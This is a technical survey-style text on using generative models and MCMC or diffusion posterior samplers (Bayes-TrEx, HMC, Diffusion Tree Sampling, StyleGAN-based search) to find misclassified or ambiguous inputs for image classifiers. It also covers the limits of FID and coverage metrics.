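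The same experiment reveals a more serious weakness in FID. The 10,000 images score 4.13, which would normally be considered excellent, but they make up less than 1% of the training set. A program that only replayed these stored photographs would get the same score, because FID compares only means and covariances, and a small subset can match both. Vashist and colleagues also give a two-dimensional example in which two clearly different pentagons of points have a distance of exactly zero.

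Rare images hardly affect FID. Suppose, for example, that one feature follows a standard bell curve, except that 1% of images form a group five standard deviations away. Leaving out this group gives an FID of about 0.016 for that feature, while keeping it but shifting every image by a fifth of a standard deviation gives 0.04. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise warns that sharp images can mask mode collapse when realism and coverage share a single score.

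Recall is meant to measure coverage separately. The evaluator draws a ball around each generated image, reaching to one of its nearest generated neighbours, and counts the share of real images that fall inside any ball. But *M3-Score* (2026), a proposal for evaluating generated radiology images, points out that when a generator drops part of the data, its remaining images can be further apart, which enlarges the balls and can raise recall. The proposal instead centres the balls on real images and counts how many contain a generated one. This measure, called coverage, can't rise when generated images disappear.

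In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) ran simple checks on six pairs of such metrics, for instance by removing nine of ten clusters from artificial data. Every metric failed many of them, so any figure for how much of the data a generator covers is rough.

### How missing images hide failures

The sampler can return only inputs that the generator can make. Suppose a classifier confidently misreads two styles of "7", one with a crossbar and one with a long hook, and real writers use the two styles equally often. With an accurate generator, each style makes up half of the sampled failures. If the generator produces crossed sevens at a tenth of their real rate, their share falls to about 9%. If it produces none, hooked sevens make up all the sampled failures. The samples match the prediction target equally well in all three cases, so the investigator has no sign that a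 failure is missing.

The generator's gaps are also likely to fall where the classifier is weakest, because developers often train both on the same images, and a style with few examples is hard for both to learn. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that VAEs and GANs have limited diversity and note that their method could use better generators as they appear.

### Diffusion models and rare images

Diffusion models are the obvious candidates, and they cover more of the data than some older generators. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) lists ImageNet recall scores of 0.57 for DiT and 0.59 for SiT, two models of this family, against 0.28 for the GAN BigGAN-deep. A later GAN, StyleGAN-XL, reaches 0.53, so the type of model doesn't explain the whole gap. Real photographs got a recall of only about 0.5 in the experiment by Vashist and colleagues, which used slightly different settings, so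 a score of 0.57 doesn't mean that the model covers 57% of the data.

Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, compared generated and real images using the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct images in a set. On ImageNet and on collections of faces and everyday scenes, the real images were more diverse than the output of every generator they tested, including diffusion models. Diversity also fell when they trained a model on less data. They attribute part of the shortfall to the training sets, since a finite sample is on average less diverse than the population it comes from.

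The results are worse for rare classes. *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) tested the image generator Stable Diffusion on rare classes from the wildlife collection iNaturalist. Recall was 0.15 and coverage 0.27, and the paper's improved sampling method raised these only to 0.19 and 0.31. In *CORAL*, Rodriguez, Stromberg and colleagues (2025) found that diffusion models trained on unbalanced data produce rare classes with little variety and with features borrowed from common ones. The imbalance itself contributed to this, in addition to the small number of examples. Borrowed features are a particular problem for testing a classifier, because the picture may no longer clearly belong to the class it is supposed to show.

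The true distribution of artificial data is known, so a generator can be checked against it directly. *Radial Tail Repair* (2026) trained diffusion models on 150-dimensional data with many extreme values and found that they covered the extremes inaccurately. One model designed for such data seemed to do better, but mainly because it started from noise that already contained extreme values. A correction applied after training recovered much of what was missing.

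Papers disagree somewhat about how bad the problem is. *Boost-and-Skip* (2025) describes diffusion models as learning the data distribution effectively even for rare examples, whereas *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) concludes from earlier work that diffusion models and GANs both under-represent low-density regions. Both could be right if the models can produce rare images but seldom do. *Boost-and-Skip* gets more of these images by starting from noise with a larger variance.

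Bayes-TrEx can sample an image that the generator makes too rarely, because a good match to the target compensates for a low prior, but it can never sample an image that the generator cannot make. The sampler also has to run the generator at every move, which makes fast diffusion models that need only a few steps per image attractive. However, *One Pass Is Not Enough* notes that these models cover less of the data as the number of steps shrinks, so choosing a generator may mean trading coverage for speed.

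### Searching near one image

To find natural adversarial examples near a chosen starting image, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a GAN with 64 latent numbers on MNIST, plus an inverter, a network that estimates which latent vector $z'$ would produce a given image *x*. They then looked for the nearest latent vector that changes the classifier's answer:

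$$z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \lVert \tilde z - z' \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad c(g(\tilde z)) \neq c(x)$$

Here *c* is the class with the highest confidence. The search tries thousands of random vectors close to $z'$, widens the radius a little if none of them changes the predicted class, and repeats. It needs no access to the classifier's internals. In one case, dimming the vertical stroke of a "5" made a neural network classify it as a "3".

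The distance to $z^*$ measures robustness. Over 100 test digits, it averaged 1.24 for a random forest (a classifier built from decision trees) with 90.45% accuracy and 1.61 for a neural network with 98.71% accuracy. Two random vectors of 64 standard Gaussian numbers are about 11 apart, so these searches ended close to where they began.

The prior $p(z)$ doesn't appear in the formula. The result shows how little a particular digit has to change before the classifier's answer changes, but not how common such digits are. Because the search keeps the nearest change, the result will usually lie just past the decision boundary, where confidence is moderate. Bayes-TrEx can instead search for mistakes at a confidence near 1, anywhere in the data distribution. Repeating the local search from every test image would cover more inputs, but the starting points would still miss whatever the test set misses.

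Zhao and colleagues assume that a small latent change doesn't change the true class, though they report exceptions. They also mention doubts about whether GANs learn the whole distribution. Their inverter could provide a rough check. If a real digit looks visibly different after passing through the inverter and the generator, either the inverter didn't find the right latent vector or the generator can't produce that digit. Adjusting the latent vector directly to fit the image, which they found improved their results, would help show which is the case.

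## Drawing samples, and searching without sampling

The posterior formula gives the relative probability of any latent vector, but no direct way to draw samples from the posterior. Booth and colleagues used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which proposes a long sequence of small random moves and accepts or rejects each one so that, in the long run, the vectors it visits are distributed according to the posterior. Newer samplers use trained networks for the same purpose. Many software testers search for individual inputs instead of sampling.

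### Random-walk Metropolis

For CLEVR scenes, Booth and colleagues used random-walk Metropolis, one of the simplest MCMC algorithms. Each step starts from the current latent vector *z*:

1. Make a small random change to *z* to get a proposal, *z′*.
2. Render *z′*, run the classifier on the picture, and calculate the ratio of the two posterior values:

$$r = \frac{p(z')\; p(u = t \mid g(z'))}{p(z)\; p(u = t \mid g(z))}$$

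3. Move to *z′* with probability min(1, *r*). Otherwise stay at *z* and count it again as a sample.

The unknown denominator of Bayes' rule cancels out of the ratio.

Suppose the target is a confidence of 1, σ is 0.05 and the prior is a standard Gaussian. The current vector has $\lVert z \rVert^2 = 5$ and a confidence of 0.90, so the logarithm of its posterior value is −2.5 − 2 = −4.5. For a proposal with $\lVert z' \rVert^2 = 7$ and a confidence of 0.95, the logarithm is −3.5 − 0.5 = −4. The ratio of the proposal's posterior value to the current one is exp(0.5), or 1.65, so the algorithm always accepts the move. It accepts the reverse move only 61% of the time. Moves in the two directions are equally frequent when the chain visits the proposed vector 1.65 times as often as the current one, which matches the ratio of their posterior values.

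A scene graph contains continuous quantities, such as an object's position, and discrete ones, such as its colour. Booth and colleagues shifted the continuous ones by an amount drawn from a Gaussian and drew the discrete ones from a list of options weighted towards the current value. The algorithm uses the classifier's output but not its gradient, so it works with CLEVR, whose renderer can't be differentiated.

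The chain moves slowly because its random steps partly cancel out. Covering a distance *D* with steps of size *s* takes roughly $(D/s)^2$ accepted moves. If a narrow target forces steps of 0.1, travelling a distance of 2 takes about 400 accepted moves.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

For digits and clothing, the generator and the classifier are both neural networks, so a computer can calculate how the posterior changes in every latent direction. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses these slopes to make long moves that still have a good chance of acceptance. It treats the negative logarithm of the posterior as the height of a landscape. For a target of confidence 1 in class *i*, the height is

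$$U(z) = \frac{\lVert z \rVert^2}{2} + \frac{\left(1 - f_i(g(z))\right)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The algorithm gives the current point a random push, *p*, and simulates how a ball would roll from there. Each small time step ε has three parts:

$$p \leftarrow p - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(z), \qquad z \leftarrow z + \varepsilon p, \qquad p \leftarrow p - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(z)$$

After several of these steps, the algorithm proposes the point at the end of the path. A perfectly simulated ball would conserve its total energy, $H = U(z) + \lVert p \rVert^2/2$, and the algorithm would accept every proposal. Finite time steps cause small errors, so the algorithm accepts with probability $\min(1, e^{H - H'})$, where $H$ is the energy at the start of the path and $H'$ is the energy at the end.

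A very short path is little better than a random walk, and a very long one can curve back to where it began. Booth and colleagues used the No-U-Turn sampler, which extends the path forwards and backwards in time, doubling its length until the two ends start to approach each other. The sampler then picks a point along the path.

The slopes help little where the classifier gives the target class almost no confidence. At σ = 0.05, the pull towards the target is $400 f(1-f)^2$ times the rate at which the log-odds of the class change, where *f* is the current confidence. This factor is 50 at a confidence of 0.5, about 4 at 0.01 and only 0.04 at 0.0001. With five latent numbers, the prior's pull towards the centre is around 2, so a chain that starts where the confidence is almost zero behaves much as if there were no target.

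### The cost of a run

Booth and colleagues ran their 2021 experiments on a single GeForce 1080, a graphics card from 2016.

| | CLEVR | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Random-walk Metropolis | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
| Samples | 500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Seconds per sample | 3.75 | 1.18 | 1.96 |
| Total time | 31 minutes | 39 minutes | 65 minutes |

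CLEVR is slow because each proposal requires a new rendering. For digits, one pass through such small networks takes milliseconds, so most of the 1.18 seconds probably went to the many slope calculations along each path. These times are for one prediction target. Running all 45 pairs of digits one after another would take about 30 hours.

### Burn-in, correlation and separate peaks

A chain's early samples reflect its starting point, which is usually unrepresentative of the target distribution. Users normally discard these samples, called the burn-in. In their 2020 experiments, Booth and colleagues ran many chains in parallel from random draws of the prior, each for longer than they considered the burn-in to be, and kept only the last state of each chain.

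Successive samples from one chain are also similar, so they contain less information than the same number of independent draws. If neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.95 and the correlation decays geometrically with distance, 500 samples determine an average about as precisely as 13 independent ones. Keeping only the final state of each parallel chain avoids this problem, but every chain then needs its own burn-in.

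Separate peaks are harder to deal with. In the earlier example with one latent number, the classifier's confidence crosses 0.5 gently at *z* = −1.5 and steeply at *z* = 1.5, and five in six samples should come from the gentle crossing. If the confidence is close to 1 halfway between them and σ = 0.05, the likelihood there is about exp(−50) times its maximum. A chain that takes steps of 0.2 would have to pass through that region or jump 15 times its usual distance, so it will stay at whichever crossing it reaches first. Booth and colleagues state that the starting point makes no difference after enough burn-in. This is true in theory, but the burn-in required could be impractically long.

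Researchers usually start several chains in different places and check that they agree. This can show that chains have settled on different peaks, but it misses any peak that none of them found. Booth and colleagues say that deciding when to stop sampling is an open problem. The best methods they cite need either a trusted reference sampler or a posterior with a convenient shape, such as a log-concave one, which can have only one peak. They had neither for a classifier's posterior, so they chose the number of samples based on how well the runs seemed to perform and how much computing they took.

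### Matching the target without exploring the posterior

The main quantitative check in both papers is whether the classifier's confidence on the samples matches the target. Booth and colleagues take close matches as a sign of "sampler success". But in the example with two crossings, a chain stuck at one of them always returns inputs on which the classifier's confidence is 0.5, so it would pass the check while missing either a sixth or five sixths of the posterior.

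Something similar seems to have happened in the 2020 experiments with a GAN. Booth and colleagues drew the final set with replacement from the last states of the parallel chains, and fewer than ten distinct latent vectors remained. They attribute this to the classifier's overconfidence on sharp images. For an even split between "8" and "9", the samples missed the target by an average of only 5.31 percentage points per class, compared with 7.66 for the VAE, but so few distinct images can't show how varied the ambiguous inputs are.

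The check does catch some failures. In 2021, Booth and colleagues trained a GAN on clothing without trousers and tried to sample images that the classifier would confidently call trousers. They report this run as a failure because the confidences didn't reach the target. For CLEVR scenes without cylinders, the confidence that a scene contained two cylinders averaged 0.545, with a standard deviation of 0.230. At σ = 0.05, a scene with confidence 0.75 has more than a trillion times the likelihood of one with confidence 0.55. A converged chain would rarely visit both unless the higher-confidence scenes were extraordinarily rare, so these chains were probably still moving towards the target when they stopped.

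Even the easier request for two blue spheres, with blue spheres available, gave a mean confidence of 0.892 and a standard deviation of 0.245. Confidence can't exceed 1, so a spread this large means some scenes had a confidence below 0.5, where the likelihood is less than exp(−50) of its maximum. Either the results include some burn-in, or some of the ten runs never reached the target.

For digits, rejection sampling is a simple way to check the chains. It draws images straight from the generator and accepts each with a probability equal to its likelihood relative to a perfect match. The accepted images are independent draws from exactly the relaxed posterior, with no burn-in and no risk of getting stuck. A graphics card should need only minutes to generate a million images from such small networks. If one image in 10,000 matches, that gives about 100 independent samples, enough to see whether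 a chain has missed a common kind of input. MCMC is more useful for rarer targets and slow generators. At the same match rate and 3.75 seconds per CLEVR scene, rejection sampling would take more than ten hours to find a single match.

Booth and colleagues limited their method to low-dimensional latent spaces, such as the five numbers that generate each digit, because they consider high-dimensional MCMC an open problem. Modern image generators start from hundreds or thousands of random numbers, so the newer samplers matter for testing classifiers on larger images.

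### Training a second model to sample

*Outsourced Diffusion Sampling* (Venkatraman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the chain with a diffusion model. The model learns to turn random noise into latent vectors *z* that follow the posterior, and the unchanged image generator turns those vectors into pictures.

Ordinary diffusion models learn from examples, but nobody has examples from the posterior. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore train their sampler by trial and error. It generates a latent vector through a sequence of denoising steps, and the computer evaluates the unnormalised posterior, $R(z) = p(z)\,r(g(z))$, where *r* measures how well the picture fits the request. Training then reduces

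$$\left(\log \frac{Z\; P_F(\tau)}{R(z)\; P_B(\tau \mid z)}\right)^2$$

Here τ is the whole sequence of steps, $P_F$ is the probability that the sampler takes those steps, and $P_B$ is the probability of retracing them by adding noise to *z*. If the loss is zero for every sequence, the sampler produces latent vectors in the right proportions. The method doesn't need gradients from the classifier or the generator.

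The model learns *Z*, a number that by the end of training estimates the denominator in Bayes' rule. This could be valuable for testing a classifier because, if *r* is the Gaussian likelihood scaled to a maximum of 1, *Z* is roughly the share of the generator's images that meet the target, which can't be determined from the samples alone.

In one experiment, Venkatraman and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 classifier to make an unconditional generator produce images of a chosen class. The generator was a flow model, which turns noise into an image along a smooth path, and its latent vector had 3,072 numbers. The table shows the typical (geometric mean) confidence in the requested class, calculated from the average log-probability.

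| Sampler | Typical confidence | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.003 | 84.79 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.061 | 46.69 |
| Outsourced diffusion | 0.035 | 34.28 |
| Adjoint matching | 0.046 | 19.45 |

Adjoint matching retrains the flow model and needs the classifier's gradients. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo got the highest confidence but a worse FID than either trained method, so the images that best fitted the request were not the most representative of the class. The typical confidences are low because they are geometric means, which fall sharply when even a few images get almost no confidence. Training the outsourced sampler took about 5 hours on an A100, compared with 12 hours for adjoint matching. The A100 is much faster than the card used for Bayes-TrEx.

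Outsourced diffusion had a larger advantage over MCMC in other tests. For faces that had to match a text description, MCMC chains in the latent space of StyleGAN3 sometimes got stuck in poor regions. Their average score was −0.62, compared with 1.23 for outsourced diffusion's trained sampler. The trained sampler's faces were less varied, with a diversity of 0.26 compared with 0.31 for MCMC. For protein structures, where slopes weren't available, a random walk through 448 latent numbers scored −0.64, and the trained sampler scored 0.42.

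These are all tests of conditional generation, which aims to produce good examples of something. The same formula could inspect a classifier if *r* were replaced by the Gaussian likelihood from Bayes-TrEx, but Venkatraman and colleagues didn't test that. Inspecting a classifier may be harder, because about a tenth of CIFAR-10 images belong to any given class, whereas a prediction worth inspecting can be thousands of times rarer. A sampler that learns by trial and error has to find some matching images before it can learn to make more.

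### Steering a diffusion model

Another approach is to steer a diffusion model while it generates an image. This is difficult because the classifier can classify only a finished image, but the steering has to begin when the image is almost entirely noise.

Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) deals with this by estimating the finished image from the noisy one in a single step. It runs the classifier on the estimate and adjusts the noisy image slightly to improve the fit. The estimate is the average of everything the noisy image might become. If the noisy image might become a "1" or a "7", the estimate is a blend of the two, and the classifier's output for the blend can differ from its output for either digit. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (Jain, Sareen and colleagues, 2025) checked such estimates on simple two-dimensional data and found them accurate near the end of the process but close to random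 at the beginning.

Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, examined the consequences. They replaced the prior with a finite set of stored examples, $x_1, \dots, x_N$, for which the exact posterior is easy to calculate at every noise level. Each example gets a weight

$$w_i \;\propto\; \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert y - A(x_i) \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

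where *A* is a measurement and *y* its observed value. This is the Bayes-TrEx relaxation if *A* is the classifier and *y* is the prediction target, although their experiments used simple artificial distributions and no classifiers.

In six problems with nonlinear measurements, the standard version of DPS often missed peaks of the posterior, gave them the wrong relative weights, or produced samples from peaks that the posterior doesn't have. Adjusting the strength of the steering helped in several cases but didn't fix all of them. More elaborate approximations, which work only for linear measurements, also produced samples that contradicted the measurement, even when the true posterior had a single peak. Burns and Fridovich-Keil used the exact prior in these tests, so a badly trained diffusion model can't explain the errors. They attribute them to a wrong estimate of the posterior's spread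 midway through sampling. A sample can then drift to where the target has almost no influence, and from there the diffusion model finishes it as an ordinary image.

Someone inspecting a classifier can detect samples that miss the target by running the classifier on the finished images, so these samples are only a nuisance. Missing peaks and wrong proportions are more serious because the remaining samples don't reveal them.

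Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) is meant to correct the proportions. It processes many noisy images, called particles, together. At each step, it removes a little noise from every particle, weights each by how promising it looks, then copies particles with high weights and drops those with low ones. With exact weights and unlimited particles, the result would follow the posterior. In practice, a bad early estimate can eliminate particles that would have become good images, and many of the remaining particles can be copies of the same few earlier ones.

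*Generative diffusion posterior sampling for informative likelihoods* (Zhao, 2025) focuses on observations that are unusual under the prior, as they normally are when someone asks for a rare prediction. Zhao's sampler adds noise to the observation as well as the particles, so that it can compare each particle with an equally noisy target. On an artificial 256-dimensional distribution with a known posterior, its average distance from that posterior was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for an earlier SMC method called TDS and 1.31 for DPS. With a very unusual observation, the distances rose to 0.68, 0.87 and 4.00. Zhao didn't test the sampler on images, and its efficient formulas assume a linear measurement, whereas a neural-network classifier is nonlinear.

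Diffusion Tree Sampling, the method that Jain and colleagues propose, learns from its earlier attempts. It arranges partly denoised images in a tree that starts from pure noise, with each branch representing a different way of removing the next bit of noise. It repeats four operations:

1. Selection: move down the tree, choosing branches at random but favouring those that have led to good images.
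2. Expansion: on reaching a point with room for another branch, add one. Points with more visits can have more branches.
3. Rollout: remove the remaining noise in the ordinary way to get a finished image.
4. Backup: run the classifier on that image and use the result to update the value of every point along the path.

The value *V* of a noisy image $x_t$ is the logarithm of the average fit that its descendants achieve:

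$$V(x_t) = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{V(x_{t-1})}\right]$$

For a finished image, *V* is the logarithm of the classifier's confidence in the requested class. The estimates for very noisy images therefore come from finished images rather than a one-step guess. With unlimited attempts, the samples follow the posterior exactly, but drawing more images than a finite tree can supply gives repeats.

Jain and colleagues compared the method with DPS, SMC, TDS and DAS, another SMC method, by generating images of a requested MNIST digit or CIFAR-10 class. Each method had a computing budget of a million runs of the diffusion model. The table again shows the geometric mean confidence in the requested class. The FIDs are on a different scale from those given earlier, so they can be compared only within the table.

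| Sampler | MNIST confidence | MNIST FID | CIFAR-10 confidence | CIFAR-10 FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 0.72 | 0.359 | 0.998 | 0.486 |
| SMC | 0.998 | 0.060 | 0.90 | 0.313 |
| TDS | 0.999 | 0.087 | 0.96 | 0.487 |
| DAS | 0.98 | 0.039 | 0.56 | 0.241 |
| Diffusion Tree Sampling | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.74 | 0.195 |

On both datasets, the sampler that scored highest on confidence was far from the best by FID. DPS's images matched the CIFAR-10 classes almost perfectly but often looked unlike anything the diffusion model would normally produce. TDS tended to return a narrow range of images, and when Jain and colleagues asked for any even digit, it produced too many "2"s and too few "4"s. An investigator who relied on those samples would misjudge which digits are common.

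Jain and colleagues also sampled from artificial two-dimensional distributions with a known target, and Diffusion Tree Sampling followed the target more accurately than the other methods. They didn't use it to inspect a classifier, though, and FID may be the wrong measure for that. FID compares the samples with real images of the requested class, so it penalises a sampler for returning a picture of a deer that the classifier confidently classifies as a horse. Someone inspecting the classifier would want to find that picture. A fair test would compare the samples with a known posterior, as in the two-dimensional experiments. Rejection sampling from a small generator could provide such a posterior for a classifier.

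### From sampling to searching

Jain and colleagues also describe a search version of their method. The main difference is that the search adds a bonus to the values of rarely visited branches and takes the branch with the highest total, instead of choosing at random in proportion to the values. It is designed to find one very good image rather than a representative sample. With Stable Diffusion, which makes images 512 pixels on a side, the search needed as little as a fifth of the computing required to generate many images and keep the best.

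Software testers have long used searches of this kind, because one input that exposes a fault can be enough to start debugging. A genetic search, for example, starts with a population of latent vectors and gives each one a fitness score. If the aim is a tie between "1" and "7", the score could be the negative of the difference between the two confidences. The search keeps the fittest vectors, combines pairs of them, makes small random changes to the offspring, and repeats. It doesn't need slopes, and its score can be unrelated to probability. But after many generations, much of the population may descend from a few early successes, so the number of times a kind of image appears is a poor measure of how common it is.

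### Mixing and truncation with StyleGAN

Mimicry is a test generator that searches for inputs near a decision boundary. It uses StyleGAN, a GAN that converts the random vector *z* into an intermediate vector *w* and then feeds *w* into each layer of the image generator. Early layers control the overall shape, and later layers control the fine detail. This makes it possible to take some layers from an image of one class and the rest from an image of another class, or to blend the two gradually.

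Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, built on Mimicry to study truncation, a common way to make GAN images look more realistic. Truncation moves *w* towards its average, $\bar w$:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w), \qquad 0 < \psi \leq 1$$

At ψ = 1, nothing changes. At ψ = 0.6, every vector is 40% closer to the average, so the variance falls to 36% of its original value. The images look more typical but are less varied.

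They tested two procedures. In style mixing, the search starts with a generated image of a known class, picks the rival classes that receive the classifier's highest confidence scores, and blends in features of a rival. A binary search then finds the smallest blend that changes the classifier's answer, while two measures of similarity keep the image close to the original. Ten halvings locate the change to within a thousandth of the full range, provided the answer changes only once in that range.

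The other procedure uses truncation alone. It starts at ψ = 1 and lowers ψ step by step until the classifier's answer changes. A third variant, called adaptive, adjusts the truncation separately for each random starting vector, or seed, before style mixing begins. This allows it to use seeds that would otherwise fail the initial checks.

The searches continued until they had 25 boundary images for each setting. Two assessors then judged whether each image was still a valid example of its original class, without knowing how it was made. Each cell gives the number of valid images and the number of seeds used.

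| Dataset | Mixing, no truncation | Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | Mixing, adaptive | Truncation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11 from 504 | 20 from 455 | 15 from 161 | 19 from 499 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 23 from 431 | 24 from 392 | 22 from 169 | 25 from 93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 from 275 | 17 from 158 | 13 from 255 | 16 from 266 |

Moderate truncation increased the number of valid images on all three datasets, but the effect on Fashion-MNIST was tiny because nearly all its images were already valid. On MNIST, truncation also reduced diversity (the average perceptual difference between images) from 0.194 to 0.152. The adaptive variant had a diversity of 0.252 and needed about a third as many seeds.

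No procedure was best everywhere. Merabishvili and colleagues state in the abstract that mixing finds more faults than truncation alone. On Fashion-MNIST, however, truncation alone found more valid images from far fewer seeds, and elsewhere in the paper they call it the most efficient option. With 25 images per setting and two assessors, small differences in the table are not reliable.

The paper's "fault rate" measures how productive the search was. The 26.8% for truncation alone on Fashion-MNIST is 25 valid images divided by 93 seeds. It doesn't mean that the classifier gets 26.8% of clothing images wrong, because the search deliberately changed each image until the classifier's answer changed.

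### What a search gives up

We can't use a search to estimate how common different kinds of input are. In the example with two crossings, how often the search returns each crossing depends on how many starting points lead there, not on how common that crossing is under the generator. It might find both equally often, or the steep one more often, and either result would be fine for a search. To weight the results afterwards, we would need the probability that the search returns each input, which we can rarely calculate.

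The inputs can also be atypical of the prediction under study. Style mixing, like the search near a single image, stops just past the decision boundary, so it seldom finds confident mistakes. Truncation concentrates the images around an average, which leaves out unusual ones. The truncation-only procedure also skips any seed whose image the classifier gets wrong at the start. Some of those images will be malformed, but others may be ordinary failures.

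A search, however, can be very fast. Ten halvings need ten images, whereas a Bayes-TrEx run for digits collects 2,000 samples, each requiring many slope calculations. A search also avoids having to decide whether a chain has converged, because an image that people recognise as a "5" and the classifier calls a "3" is a mistake however it was found. Searching has less of an advantage on large images than it once did. Venkatraman and colleagues applied their trained sampler to Stable Diffusion 3, with 65,536 latent numbers and images 512 pixels on a side, where they considered Hamiltonian Monte Carlo too computationally demanding to run.

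An investigator could also combine the two approaches by using a quick search to find inputs that match the target, then starting MCMC chains from them. This would avoid the long initial phase in which the slopes give almost no guidance. If chains from different inputs never meet, the investigator knows that there are several separate kinds of matching input, but not how common each kind is.

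## Ambiguous examples and the decision boundary

Booth and colleagues used VAEs to look for inputs that split the classifier's confidence evenly between two classes. They found ties for 38 of the 45 pairs of digits and 28 of the 45 pairs of clothing classes. The near-ties in the two test sets cover only 10 and 12 pairs, respectively. The confidences came close to the target, such as 0.474 and 0.477 for "9" and "0".

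### Pairs without a tie, and ties among all ten digits

One of the seven digit pairs without a tie was "0" and "7". Booth and colleagues point out that these digits look very different, which suggests that the classifier separates them well. But the layout of the generator's latent space could also explain the missing tie. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) shows the latent space of a VAE trained on all ten digits, where the route from the "0"s to the "7"s runs through the "4"s. Where "0" and "7" have equal confidence on such a route, "4" has most of the confidence, so neither can reach 0.5. With five latent numbers there may be a way around the "4"s, but the sampler would have to find it. When Weiss and colleagues trained a generator on only "0"s and "7"s, it produced a 0 with the top bar of a 7, in which both digits were clearly visible. A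 picture that splits the classifier between "0" and "7" may therefore exist even though the sampler didn't find one.

Booth and colleagues also sampled images for which the classifier gives each of the ten digits about 10% confidence. These images are very blurry and don't look like real handwriting. They find this unsurprising, since even a person would struggle to write something that resembles all ten digits equally. Spreading confidence evenly is about the best a digit classifier can do with an unreadable image, because it can't answer "none of these". The images therefore show sensible behaviour on bad input from a VAE that is prone to blur, rather than a region where real handwriting is ambiguous among all ten digits.

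### Changing one class into another

To see which features matter, Booth and colleagues changed the target confidence in steps of 0.1, from full confidence in one class to full confidence in another. From "8" to "9", the lower loop of the digit generally shrinks until only a stroke is left. People use the same feature to tell these digits apart, so the classifier seems to have learned a sensible distinction.

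Most of the images sampled between T-shirt and trousers have short sleeves at the top and two separate legs at the bottom. Booth and colleagues conclude that legs are important for classifying an image as trousers, and sleeves and a wide top for classifying it as a T-shirt. Legs appear even when the target is 0.9 for T-shirt and 0.1 for trousers, but the classifier's average confidence on those samples was 0.936 for T-shirt and 0.029 for trousers. Legs alone are evidently not enough for this classifier to label an image as trousers.

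The generator also affects what these sequences look like. A VAE trained on T-shirts and trousers tends to fill the space between them with overlays of the two, so sleeves and legs would appear together in the intermediate images even if the classifier ignored one of them. To test whether the classifier uses legs, one could fill in the gap between the legs in a single image, change nothing else, and measure how much the confidence changes. The sequences are useful for finding features to test this way.

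### Why GAN sampling rarely found ties

All these ties came from VAEs. Booth and colleagues rarely found any with GANs, which produce sharper images. They considered that the GAN might make the posterior too hard to sample, or that the classifier might rarely be ambiguous on sharp, realistic images.

To decide between them, they trained a new classifier to be ambiguous about every image. For an image of a "0", the training target was 0.5 for "0" and 0.5 for "1". For a "1", it was split evenly between "1" and "2", and so on, with "9" paired with "0". They then used the same GAN to sample ties from this classifier and found them for all ten pairs. They concluded that the ordinary classifier is rarely ambiguous on sharp images.

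The argument also has to assume that a GAN that makes sampling hard for one classifier would make it hard for the other. This is doubtful because the posterior depends on the classifier. For the altered classifier, every ordinary "0" is a tie between "0" and "1", and about a tenth of the GAN's images are ordinary "0"s. A chain that starts from a random latent vector therefore has roughly a one in ten chance of starting on a tie. From there, it can move freely among the "0"s, because the likelihood is about the same for all of them.

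The ordinary classifier gives two digits roughly equal confidence in a much smaller region. Suppose that the log-odds of "1" against "7" fall steadily from 10 to −10 along a path of length 4 in latent space. Both confidences are between 0.41 and 0.59 only while the log-odds are between about 0.36 and −0.36, a stretch of about 0.15. Outside that stretch, one of the confidences soon gets so close to zero that the slopes give the sampler almost no guidance. Success with the altered classifier is a useful check that the GAN and the sampling code work together, but it doesn't show that the sampler could find a thin boundary.

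The sampler will have trouble finding ties if they are rare under the GAN. A failed search could therefore mean that ties are rare, that the chains got stuck, or both.

Any smooth generator, such as a GAN, can produce images on the classifier's decision boundary, where two digits tie for the highest confidence. If we move the latent vector gradually from one that produces a "1" to one that produces a "7", the image and the confidences also change gradually. At some point the leading digit has to change, and two digits tie at that point, though not necessarily with 0.5 each.

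A targeted search can reach it. Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, tested Mimicry, the StyleGAN tool from the previous section. Their generator had an FID of 0.91 on MNIST, compared with 11.83 for the GAN in the Bayes-TrEx experiments (part of the gap may come from different sample sizes). For an image's original class and its closest rival, the search tries to minimise

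$$\frac{|p_1 - p_2|}{p_1 + p_2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the confidences in the two classes. It could run the classifier up to 15,000 times per image.

Weissl and colleagues measured how far the resulting confidences were from an exact tie of 0.5 and 0.5, and compared Mimicry with Sinvad, a similar search that uses a VAE. On digits, the difference between the two tools was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.283). On clothing, Mimicry got significantly closer. So near-ties on GAN images exist, and with a suitable search they are no harder to find than with a VAE. This makes it more plausible that the Bayes-TrEx sampler missed ties it should have found, but doesn't prove it, because Weissl and colleagues used a different classifier. Like any search, Mimicry gives little evidence of how common ties are.

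The frequency of ambiguous images is easy to measure without MCMC, by running the ordinary classifier on a large random sample from each generator and counting the near-ties. A much lower count for the GAN would support Booth and colleagues' conclusion. To test the sampler separately, one could train a classifier to be ambiguous only on a narrow group, such as "1"s with an unusual slant that make up one image in a thousand, and check whether the chains reach it.

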